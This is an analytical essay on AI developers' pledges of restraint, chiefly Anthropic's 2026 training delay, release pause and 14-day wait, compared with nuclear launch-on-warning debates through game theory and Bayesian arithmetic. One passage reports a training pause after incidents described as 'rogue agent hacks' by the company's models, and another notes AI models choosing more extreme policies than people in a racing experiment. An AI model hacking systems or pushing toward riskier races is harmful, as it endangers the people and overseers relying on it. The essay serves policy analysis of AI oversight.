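Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he proposed principles for a federal law on advanced AI and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily, which he hoped "to formalize over time". Three of these steps are pledges of restraint: a pause in general release, a delay in training the next model, and a 14-day wait.

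On the first day, reporters confused the pause in training with the pause in release. CyberScoop described a six-week delay of a model's public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned a release in its headline but described a delay in training in its text. According to Amodei's own words, which StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The pause in release has no fixed length.

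Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. His main reasons were to improve security for the model weights and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

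On the first day of the delay, Anthropic still had its computers, its data and the people who know how to run the training. It could keep fine-tuning existing models and doing research for the next one. But it had given up some of its capacity to build models. According to Nolan, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the company wanted to resume early, it could probably start the run within days, but moving the staff back would take longer, and those staff would notice.

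Outsiders would have trouble detecting an early start. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would expose a fake pause. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on insiders. Anthropic itself wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). The public also learned of a recent pause from Anthropic after the fact. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its models.

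Anthropic paused general release of more capable models after finding that its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough for them. Until it improved the classifiers, it could still use the models itself and give them to partners. Amodei said separately that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

Customers would notice if a paused model went on sale, probably within hours. A private arrangement with a few companies would be harder to spot, though it would not break a promise about general release. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough, so it can end the pause at any time without breaking its word. Once it has the computers ready, opening access might take a day.

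Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment. The wait applies only to using models that advance the frontier for research aimed at improving capabilities, and Anthropic decides which models and research meet those descriptions. When the wait begins, the new model already exists, and staff can use it for testing, security work or ordinary business. They can also keep designing its successor with the help of older models.

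Some cases will be hard to classify. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used their models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. He considers this work mundane, but it contributes to the next model. If an engineer on the third day asks the new model to repair a data filter, the company may or may not count that as capabilities research.

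Staff and the independent evaluators who now work inside the company could see a breach, but customers could not. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, which would at least leave a record. Reversal would take minutes because it requires only a change of permissions. A breach could also have lasting effects, because researchers would still know any useful ideas they got from the model after the rule came back into force.

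### Fourteen days or ninety

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, finds 14 days so short that the offer nearly left him speechless. He works out the time gained by assuming, generously, that it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from improving itself, that nothing useful happens during each wait, and that no backlog builds up for the next model to exploit. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. Häggström suspects that six generations is a gross overestimate, in which case the gain is smaller.

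Häggström objects even more to the condition attached to longer waits. Amodei proposes a law that would set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it, but Anthropic will not adopt that period on its own. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic could also give up the project.

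*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step towards a speed limit. He argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. He rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

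This rests on a theory about competitors that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". According to the theory, a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy the practice to win them back. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If the theory is right, a short wait that rivals copy could do more good than a long one that only Anthropic observes.

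Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, made numerical estimates relevant to the dispute. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, and used its model of how AI will speed up AI research. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout that acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges.

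Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei compares the delay of one run with the gap between companies, while Lifland estimates when dangerous AI arrives if the rest of the research continues during those six weeks.

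Häggström is right that 14 days adds very little time. Lifland still sees some value in it as practice for a longer wait. But practice alone isn't enough for Amodei's argument, which depends on Anthropic extending the period or on rivals and legislators adopting it.

### Matching clauses

Anthropic refused to be the only developer to wait 60 days. Its refusal reflects a condition in several developers' frameworks, a matching clause that lets a developer relax its restraint if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

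In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it change its requirements in response to other developers. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

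Anthropic's policy works the other way round. OpenAI starts with a requirement and may loosen it when a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's pledges to delay come into force only when the competition is favourable:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their protection, as far as it can tell.
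- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither pledge to delay would apply in the most worrying case, when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It is still free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because others are imposing similar risks, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board. It must also explain the comparison with its rivals in its next Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months.

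Google DeepMind attached a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Congress set a similar condition in 1997 when it required the United States to keep its missiles and bombers until the Russian parliament ratified START II. Ratification would be public, but AI companies keep some information about their safeguards and unreleased models secret, so it is harder to know whether a rival has comparable safeguards or a stronger model. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Its pledges to delay take effect only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence, so a rival's secrecy tends to leave Anthropic free to go ahead.

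### When the developer publishes the weights

All of these pledges assume that the developer controls the model, but a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. It can take the file off its website and stop supporting the model, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded or monitor how they use them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court.

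A developer with closed weights might break its promise not to serve a customer, but it might also keep the promise, or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. A developer that has published the weights no longer has these options. Control over the weights therefore makes a pledge of restraint possible, but also easy to break.

The times in the table are rough estimates, based on what a developer already has in place when it makes the pledge.

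| Pledge | Kept capability | Visibility from outside | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to train a more capable model | Computers, data, code, staff and earlier models, which the developer can still fine-tune | Poor; outsiders depend on the company, its staff or evaluators inside it | Days to start a run, then weeks or months to finish it |
| Not to release a finished model | The weights, unguarded versions, internal use and access for partners | Good for general release, poor for private access | Hours to days |
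| Not to use a model internally for some purpose | The running model, staff access and every other use | Very poor; only staff, evaluators and internal logs would show a breach | Minutes |
| Not to serve some customers or uses | The underlying ability, fine-tuning and the power to grant exceptions | Mixed; anyone can test the public product, but few can see special access or classified use | Minutes for an exemption, longer for a specially trained version |
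| Not to publish the weights | The file itself | Good once the weights are public | Minutes, after which the developer cannot undo it |

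## When a kept option steadies rivals and when it endangers them

Officials who wanted the United States to be able to launch on warning thought the option would make an attack less likely, while their critics thought it would make an accidental war more likely. Both could be right, because both effects grow with the chance that a president would launch before the first warheads landed. The arithmetic that follows illustrates this with invented numbers, except for the 500 Minuteman missiles that Congress required the country to keep in 1997.

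### What an attacker has to expect

Suppose a country has N missiles in silos, and a fraction s of them would survive a surprise attack. Let p be the chance that the president launches all of them before impact. On average, the attacker should then expect this many missiles in return:

N[p + (1 − p)s]

If the president launches early, all N missiles fly. If he waits, only the survivors do.

If a country has 500 missiles and 10% of them would survive a first strike, an attacker who is sure that the president will wait until the strike has landed faces 50 missiles. An attacker who sees a 30% chance of an early launch faces an average of 185, so the option deters even someone who thinks the president probably wouldn't use it. The attacker would meet either 50 missiles or 500, and a careful planner has to prepare for 500.

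Submarines make the option less valuable. War on the Rocks' *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge* counts about 400 American silo missiles with one warhead each, and more than 700 warheads on the eight or so submarines always at sea. If silo missiles survive at the same rate as in the first example, an attacker who expects the president to wait faces 740 warheads. A 30% chance of an early launch raises the expected number to 848. That is an increase of about 15%, whereas in the first example the same chance nearly quadrupled the expected retaliation. The article's writers, including Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, call the readiness to launch silo missiles under attack pointless as well as dangerous.

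### The same president and a false alarm

The president's readiness to launch also matters when nobody has attacked. Suppose the warning system produces one false alarm a century that he cannot tell from a real attack. He would launch in response with the same probability p as in a real attack. If p is 0.3, the chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is about 9%.

| Chance of launch before impact | Missiles the attacker should expect | Chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years |
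|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 185 | 9% |
| 1 | 500 | 26% |

If a rival keeps the same option with the same numbers, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of the two launches by mistake. The other would then have a real attack to respond to.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely a deliberate attack is. If both kinds of war are equally bad, an option with p = 0.3 has to cut the 30-year risk of a deliberate attack by nine percentage points to break even. Someone who puts that risk at 5% without the option should not want it, however well it deters. The Obama administration thought a disarming surprise attack very unlikely and kept the option anyway. A defender of that decision could reply that convincing false alarms happen much less often than once a century, though nobody knows the true rate.

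### How a crisis changes an alarm

How strongly anyone should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the sensors detect 99% of real attacks, and the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1 in 100,000, which works out to about one every 270 years.

On a quiet day the chance of an attack might be one in a million. Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which set off the alarm, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9%, would be real. In a severe crisis the chance might be one in a thousand. Over the same number of days, there would be 100,000 attacks and 99,000 true alarms, but still about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would be 99% likely to be real.

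A president who saw the same warning on the same equipment both times could be reasoning correctly if he waited on the quiet day and launched in the crisis, as long as he had correctly judged the chance of an attack before the warning appeared. If fear led him to put that chance at one in a thousand when it was really one in a million, he would end up 99% sure of an attack that was only 9% likely.

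A second kind of sensor helps, but less in a crisis. Suppose radars also detect 99% of attacks, fail independently of the satellites, and show nothing. On the quiet day, the probability of a real attack drops from 9% to about 0.1%. In the crisis, it drops from 99% to about 50%, so the president still cannot tell whether the attack is real.

American experts disagreed about how often the sensors gave false alarms. Early in Nixon's presidency, Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the White House staff, wrote that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, and that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. At that rate, an alarm in the crisis above would have only about a 27% chance of being real. But analysts at McDonnell Douglas called the probability of a false alarm from any one system "negligible", and that of matching false alarms from two different systems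 "infinitesimal", according to the National Security Archive.

### The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Within eight minutes NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the data across the nuclear command network. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* stresses that some people were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites detected no missiles.

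More false warnings followed in 1980. After three incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious". During one of the alarms of those two years, an official woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to call Carter when he learned the report was false. The Pentagon also called Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, early one morning about a missile that a submarine had supposedly launched off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

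The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 came at a worse time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missiles and reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and held off passing the warning up the chain of command until he had other evidence, which never came.

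On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew along a corridor that runs from the Minuteman silos in North Dakota to Moscow. Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes.

In all the known cases, people identified the mistake before a president had to decide. That counts in favour of the officers and their procedures, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Even if convincing false alarms came once a century on average, a 60-year period would probably pass without one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence", and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

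### The argument among officials

Harold Brown, later defense secretary, was on the arms-talks delegation in 1970 when he wrote that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He saw value in the option even though he conceded that it was not a "sure tactic". K. Wayne Smith, who directed programme analysis for the National Security Council, doubted that it would deter well and feared that in a crisis it could push one side or the other into acting too soon.

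Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, added that the option would let the president answer an attack with 200 or 300 missiles aimed at military targets away from cities, instead of waiting to see what survived. Perez said he was not recommending it.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, argued in a 1979 journal article that launching under attack could make up for the vulnerability of the silos and so strengthen deterrence. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), he said that a Soviet Union that had struck first would also put its remaining missiles on launch under attack. It would fire them as soon as it saw American missiles coming, so American retaliation could not destroy them on the ground. If Garwin was right, the option had to deter Soviet planners before a war started.

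*The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), the RAND report that recommended a launch-on-warning capability without a public declaration, covers both sides of the argument about stability. Critics held that two forces able to destroy each other were unstable, because in a crisis each side would want to use its missiles before it lost them. One reply was that nobody would attack missiles that might be launched before the warheads arrived. Builder and his colleagues expected the criticism to survive because it rested on "simple (or naive) logic" and the rebuttal on "more complex (or esoteric) considerations". They wanted a president to have better information than a satellite warning before he launched, but left open whether he should wait for confirmed explosions on American soil.

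Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk on the same delegation as Brown, thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during a "time of intense crisis". The Bayes example supports him, since a false alarm is hardest to dismiss during a crisis. But he also thought the United States might "be forced" into such a posture if its silos came to look vulnerable.

The two sides could argue about different dangers, as Fred Iklé and Henry Kissinger did in 1975. When Iklé called launch on warning accident-prone, Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile flew without the president's authority. That would stop a rogue crew, but not a president who gave the order because a training tape had been mistaken for an attack. Iklé took his case to the public in June 1980, the same month as one of the false alarms, with a *Washington Post* article on the growing risk of war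 by accident.

Odom also thought the sensors were "just not good enough" to tell the president that an attack on the missiles had begun. His military objection was that if the president launched the Minutemen and ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed. The training-tape alarm a few weeks after his memo supported him on the danger of false warnings, but it also counted against him because the other sensors helped expose the mistake.

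The 1978 Pentagon study raised a problem that better sensors could not solve. If communications with the president failed, someone would have to pass his authority within minutes to a successor who was alive and briefed. The president and everyone who might succeed him would need to know the warning systems well enough to judge an attack quickly.

### One sentence for two audiences

An attacker responds to his estimate of p, the chance of an early launch, but the risk of an accident depends on its true value. A government would therefore like its enemies to believe p is 0.3 when it is actually close to zero. Brown and the RAND analysts wanted roughly this.

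But a believable threat takes preparation, and the warning satellites, ready-made plan and drills that convince an enemy also make it easier for a president to launch by mistake. An enemy who believes the threat may also prepare to launch quickly. During Carter's presidency, American intelligence reported that up to 70% of Soviet long-range missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, even in normal times. Odom found the implications for American warning time the "least comforting" part of the news.

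Officials also could not easily talk the Soviets out of their suspicions. At the arms talks in 1970, Gerard Smith asked whether governments should plan to fire missiles on "possibly fallible" signals from a warning system. General Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, told his American counterpart that a military man should know the answer. Ogarkov later suggested that American military manuals assumed a launch on warning.

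The public statement of 1997 had to reassure people who feared an accident that the president would not need to hurry, while warning a potential attacker that the president might still launch promptly. A firm promise to wait would have let the attacker plan on facing 50 missiles, and a firm promise to launch would have brought the largest risk of accident in the table. The words "not rely" avoid both promises, and are probably as much as officials could honestly say, since the decision belongs to whoever is president at the time.

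Better evidence can help keep a president likely to launch in a real attack but very unlikely to launch in a false alarm. Robert Bell's remark that the United States would wait for actual detonations suggests one such form of evidence, since a training tape cannot produce an explosion that people on the ground can confirm. But if the first warheads to land are aimed at the silos, a president who waits for them to detonate loses most of the missiles.

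### Russia and China

Outsiders know less about the Russian and Chinese postures. The National Security Archive says remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia would launch a counter-strike on warning. Bruce Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved, but Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, maintains that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

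China has been moving towards a launch-on-warning option. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, described a Chinese early-warning system under development that could let the country launch before an attack destroyed its missiles. Gebara's testimony to Congress in April 2026 suggests that the work has continued. The size of China's force helps to explain the option's appeal. In 2020 it was much smaller than that of the United States or Russia, so China had fewer other weapons to fall back on and more to gain from a doubtful option.

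The option also makes it easier for China to accidentally break its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge allows China to launch in response to a real attack, but if the alarm were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first. Acton and colleagues worry that China might mistake an American missile test for an attack. They propose that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of missile tests and space launches. In 2020 China and the United States had no agreement to do so. Notification would reduce false alarms without changing any country's ability to launch.

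### Two developers who can both advance

AI developers also justify keeping the option to resume by its effect on rivals. A developer that has paused can resume, so a rival that breaks its own pause may not stay ahead for long. The matching clauses in developers' frameworks assume something like this. A simple game shows when this reasoning works.

In each round, two developers choose whether to hold back or advance. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one advances alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both advance, each gets 1, because they compete away the profits and share the danger. In a single round, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

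Now suppose the game repeats indefinitely and each developer advances for good once the other does. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, so w is near 1 for a patient developer and near 0 for one that cares only about this quarter. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − w). Breaking the pause is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more.

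This gives a developer a legitimate reason to keep its chips and staff during a pause. If it could not match a rival's breach, the rival would collect 5 in every round, and restraint would never be the rival's better choice, however patient it was. A slow response also weakens the incentive for restraint. If the rival could stay alone in front for four rounds before the other developer noticed and caught up, w would have to be at least 0.84 for restraint to hold.

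Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version, in which two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is so profitable that no threat can hold the firms to a safe pace. If the risk is high enough, a safe pace is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example in this middle range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The loss is small, but slowing down is still the wrong choice unless the rival will respond.

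They also find that when firms can hide new models for some time before deploying them, a safe pace survives at intermediate risk only if this delay is short enough. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead and keeps it when its rival finally responds.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months ahead. The threat to restart can keep both countries complying even when monitoring is patchy. At the start of the pause in his example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data.

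In Gan's example, the kept capability also grows during the pause because both countries keep adding computers. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to reach the leader's frozen position, but after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. This gives the leader less time to respond, so the monitoring has to improve, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. Missiles in silos don't become faster to launch as a treaty ages, but a pledge to stop training weakens over time if it lets the developer keep buying chips, even when the developer honours it completely.

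Nuclear strategists would recognise the weakness in the threat to restart, which works only if restarting is better than staying paused while the rival advances. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. If that figure rises above about 53% and his other numbers stay the same, a country that catches its rival cheating does better to stay paused. The rival can work this out too, so the threat is least believable when a race would be most dangerous.

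This reasoning applies only if both sides prefer joint restraint to a race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always develop unsafely earn more in total than two careful ones, unless the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Developers that disagree about the danger may therefore also disagree about whether restraint is better than racing, and a threat to race does little to deter a developer that would be happy to race.

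In the experiment, falling behind also made players more likely to choose unsafe options. This is a problem for a rule of responding only to breaches, because a developer may give up restraint simply because it is losing. Restraint might therefore be easiest between equals, but in Gan's model equals also have less time to respond to each other, since a secret advance by either would put it ahead almost at once.

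### When a report of a breach is false

The rule of advancing for good after a breach has the same flaw as launching on warning, because developers who follow it act on every report as if it were true. Suppose each round carries a 5% chance of a false report that one developer has broken the pause. Restraint then ends after 20 rounds on average, with an even chance that it ends within 14, even if nobody cheats. Developers who expect this also need slightly more patience to hold back in the first place, since w must now be at least 0.53.

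Gan leaves false findings out of his model, but reports about restraint are sometimes mistaken. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, reporters confused it with the pause in releases.

A milder response would do less damage. The developers could answer a reported breach by advancing for three rounds and then holding back again. Without false reports, this deters cheating if w is at least about 0.54, which is hardly more than the harsh rule requires. If false reports occurred in 5% of the rounds in which they held back, the developers would still hold back about 87% of the time. However, both would keep the stronger models they built during those three rounds, so after each false report restraint would resume from a more dangerous starting point.

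### Where missiles are a poor guide

On an ordinary day no president has any reason to launch a missile, but a developer that breaks its restraint can sell the result. In the game, raising the reward for advancing alone from 5 to 9 raises the weight a developer must put on the next round, if it is to keep its restraint, from 0.5 to 0.75. A developer's threat to resume is also easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because resuming would usually be profitable, while carrying out a nuclear threat would be a disaster for everyone.

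The Cold War also had two main players, while several companies in at least two countries build advanced AI. If each developer is falsely reported for a breach in 2.5% of rounds, there will be at least one false report in about 5% of rounds with two developers, as before, and in about 12% with five. With five developers, restraint under the harsh rule ends after eight rounds on average. The response would also affect every developer that had kept its word, because a company can't release a model against only one of its competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the two-company experiment to more companies. In that study, AI models chose more extreme policies than people did.

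Companies may not be free to organise a joint response either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop. By September he was proposing that democratic governments try to reach agreements with those countries, to the extent possible.

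A satellite can detect a missile launch within minutes, but an AI company might train or use a model in secret for months. Nuclear planners worried mostly about false alarms, while developers have to worry at least as much about missing a real breach. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden models suggests that delayed detection alone can undo restraint.

Some mistakes are easier to correct with AI than with missiles. A developer that releases a model because of a false report about a rival can withdraw access the next day, much as a bomber can be recalled, if the weights have stayed on its own computers. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, the developer can no more call the model back than a missile in flight. A developer that wants to be able to match a rival could therefore prepare to offer access and rule out publishing the weights. Even then, it can't undo what customers did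 with the model while they had it, or what rivals learned from seeing it.

The argument for keeping an enemy guessing applies least well to AI developers. American officials wanted Soviet planners to be unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, because that doubt might deter an attack. The customers and citizens who read a developer's pledge pose no such threat, and they gain nothing from wondering whether the company is keeping its word. Developers have a reason to keep some details secret, such as how a filter works or how they guard their model weights, because thieves could use them. But that reason doesn't justify hiding whether a company is training a model or using it for research.

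In the game, a developer holds back because its rival can catch up and will do so if the developer advances. This threat works best when the developer is certain of both. Uncertainty about whether the rival has already advanced only gives the developer a reason to advance as well. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to independent evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give such evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees, whether or not its competitors did the same.

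## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A promise of restraint alone gives rivals and customers only weak evidence that a company will hold back, because a company that doesn't intend to could publish the same promise just as easily.

Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be restrained or unrestrained. Every restrained developer makes the pledge, and an unrestrained one makes it with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer that has pledged really is restrained is

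1/(1 + q)

If every unrestrained developer pledges too, q is 1 and the listener's confidence in a developer's restraint stays at 50%. It rises to only 53% if q is 0.9, but to 83% if q is 0.2. To reach 95%, q would have to be about 0.05. So the pledge is informative only if most developers that intend to go ahead would be unwilling to make it.

In this example every restrained developer makes the pledge, so a developer that stays silent reveals that it is unrestrained. Unrestrained developers therefore have a good reason to pledge too, which pushes q back towards 1 unless a false pledge would harm them.

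Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that speakers lose nothing by making. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) recounts a well-known model in which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such talk can be more precise when the speaker and the listener have similar interests. A developer and its customers both want a model that doesn't delete the customers' files, so customers can largely believe the developer's statements about that. They have less reason to believe that the developer will give up sales to keep strangers safe.

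Non-binding statements can matter even between adversaries. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can do more than fight or back down. It may also arm, look for new allies or strike first. A government that sounds hostile risks provoking these responses, so its choice of words can reveal something about its intentions. Reassuring words are harder to trust, because a government with hostile plans has the most to gain from them.

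### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how someone can convince an opponent of a claim about his own future conduct, and answered that he should make the claim true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, who knows the house is worth more to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now gain him less than $4,000 and cost him $5,000, so the seller can see that he would rather lose the house.

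Schelling also saw that such a bet could fail if the seller found the third person and offered him a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet binds the buyer only while the third person is hard to reach or has no reason to release him. A developer that can amend its own pledge can release itself, as if the buyer had made the bet with himself.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make his statements credible. He can tie his hands by ensuring that he will be worse off if he goes back on them, for instance by speaking so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. Or he can sink costs by spending money at the start that he can't recover whatever he does later, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though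 being able to tie their hands makes war more likely.

Both methods lower q, but they work differently once the speaker is tempted to break the promise. A company that spends $50 million on a safety programme has sunk a cost that a careless company might not have paid. But by the time a rival releases a better product, that money is gone and has no bearing on the decision. A company that signs a contract to pay $50 million if it releases a certain model has tied its hands, because it still faces that payment when the rival's product appears. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signals from commitments, which scholars had often confused. A signal shows what the speaker is like now, while a commitment changes what the speaker will have reason to do later, so someone who has to rely on a pledge for years needs a commitment.

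Some actions both cost a government money and make it harder to go back on its word. The political scientist Slantchev makes this point about military moves, and it also applies to disarmament. A government that destroys a stock of weapons loses what it spent on them and would take longer to return to using them.

Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs fall due over time, while reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be partly recovered if the actor does as it said. A bond that a developer gets back after keeping its pledge for a year would be a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Politicians seem to read such signals roughly as the theory predicts. In a survey experiment with members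 of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected the members' judgements of another side's resolve.

Most of this research is about threats. Voters may think a leader weak if he threatens to fight and then backs down, but they may think him strong if he breaks a promise not to act, particularly if he tells them that danger left him no choice. A leader therefore cannot count on the public to hold him to a promise of restraint.

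### When an actor keeps its word

The condition for keeping a promise has four terms. B is the benefit an actor would get from using the capability it has promised not to use. The chance that someone detects the breach is d, and P is the penalty if that happens. R is the reversal cost, the time, money and visible effort it takes to go from restraint back to use. The actor keeps its promise when

B ≤ dP + R

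The table takes B as 100 and P as 300.

| Chance of detection (d) | Reversal cost (R) | dP + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75 | The promise fails |
| 0.25 | 40 | 115 | It holds |
| 0.5 | 0 | 150 | It holds |
| 0.05 | 40 | 55 | It fails |

In the first row, the penalty is three times the benefit, but the actor still breaks the promise because it expects to go undetected three times out of four. Either a reversal cost of 25 or a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to stop it. The last row shows that a moderate reversal cost won't keep an actor to its promise if a breach would almost certainly go unnoticed.

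An actor that breaks its promise always bears the burden of reversing its restraint (R), but faces the penalty (P) only if someone catches it. Reversal also takes time, during which others may notice, so a higher R often brings a higher chance of detection (d). For example, if crews had piled earth on the lids of missile silos, satellites could detect them digging it away, whereas crews who only have to turn keys would give no such warning.

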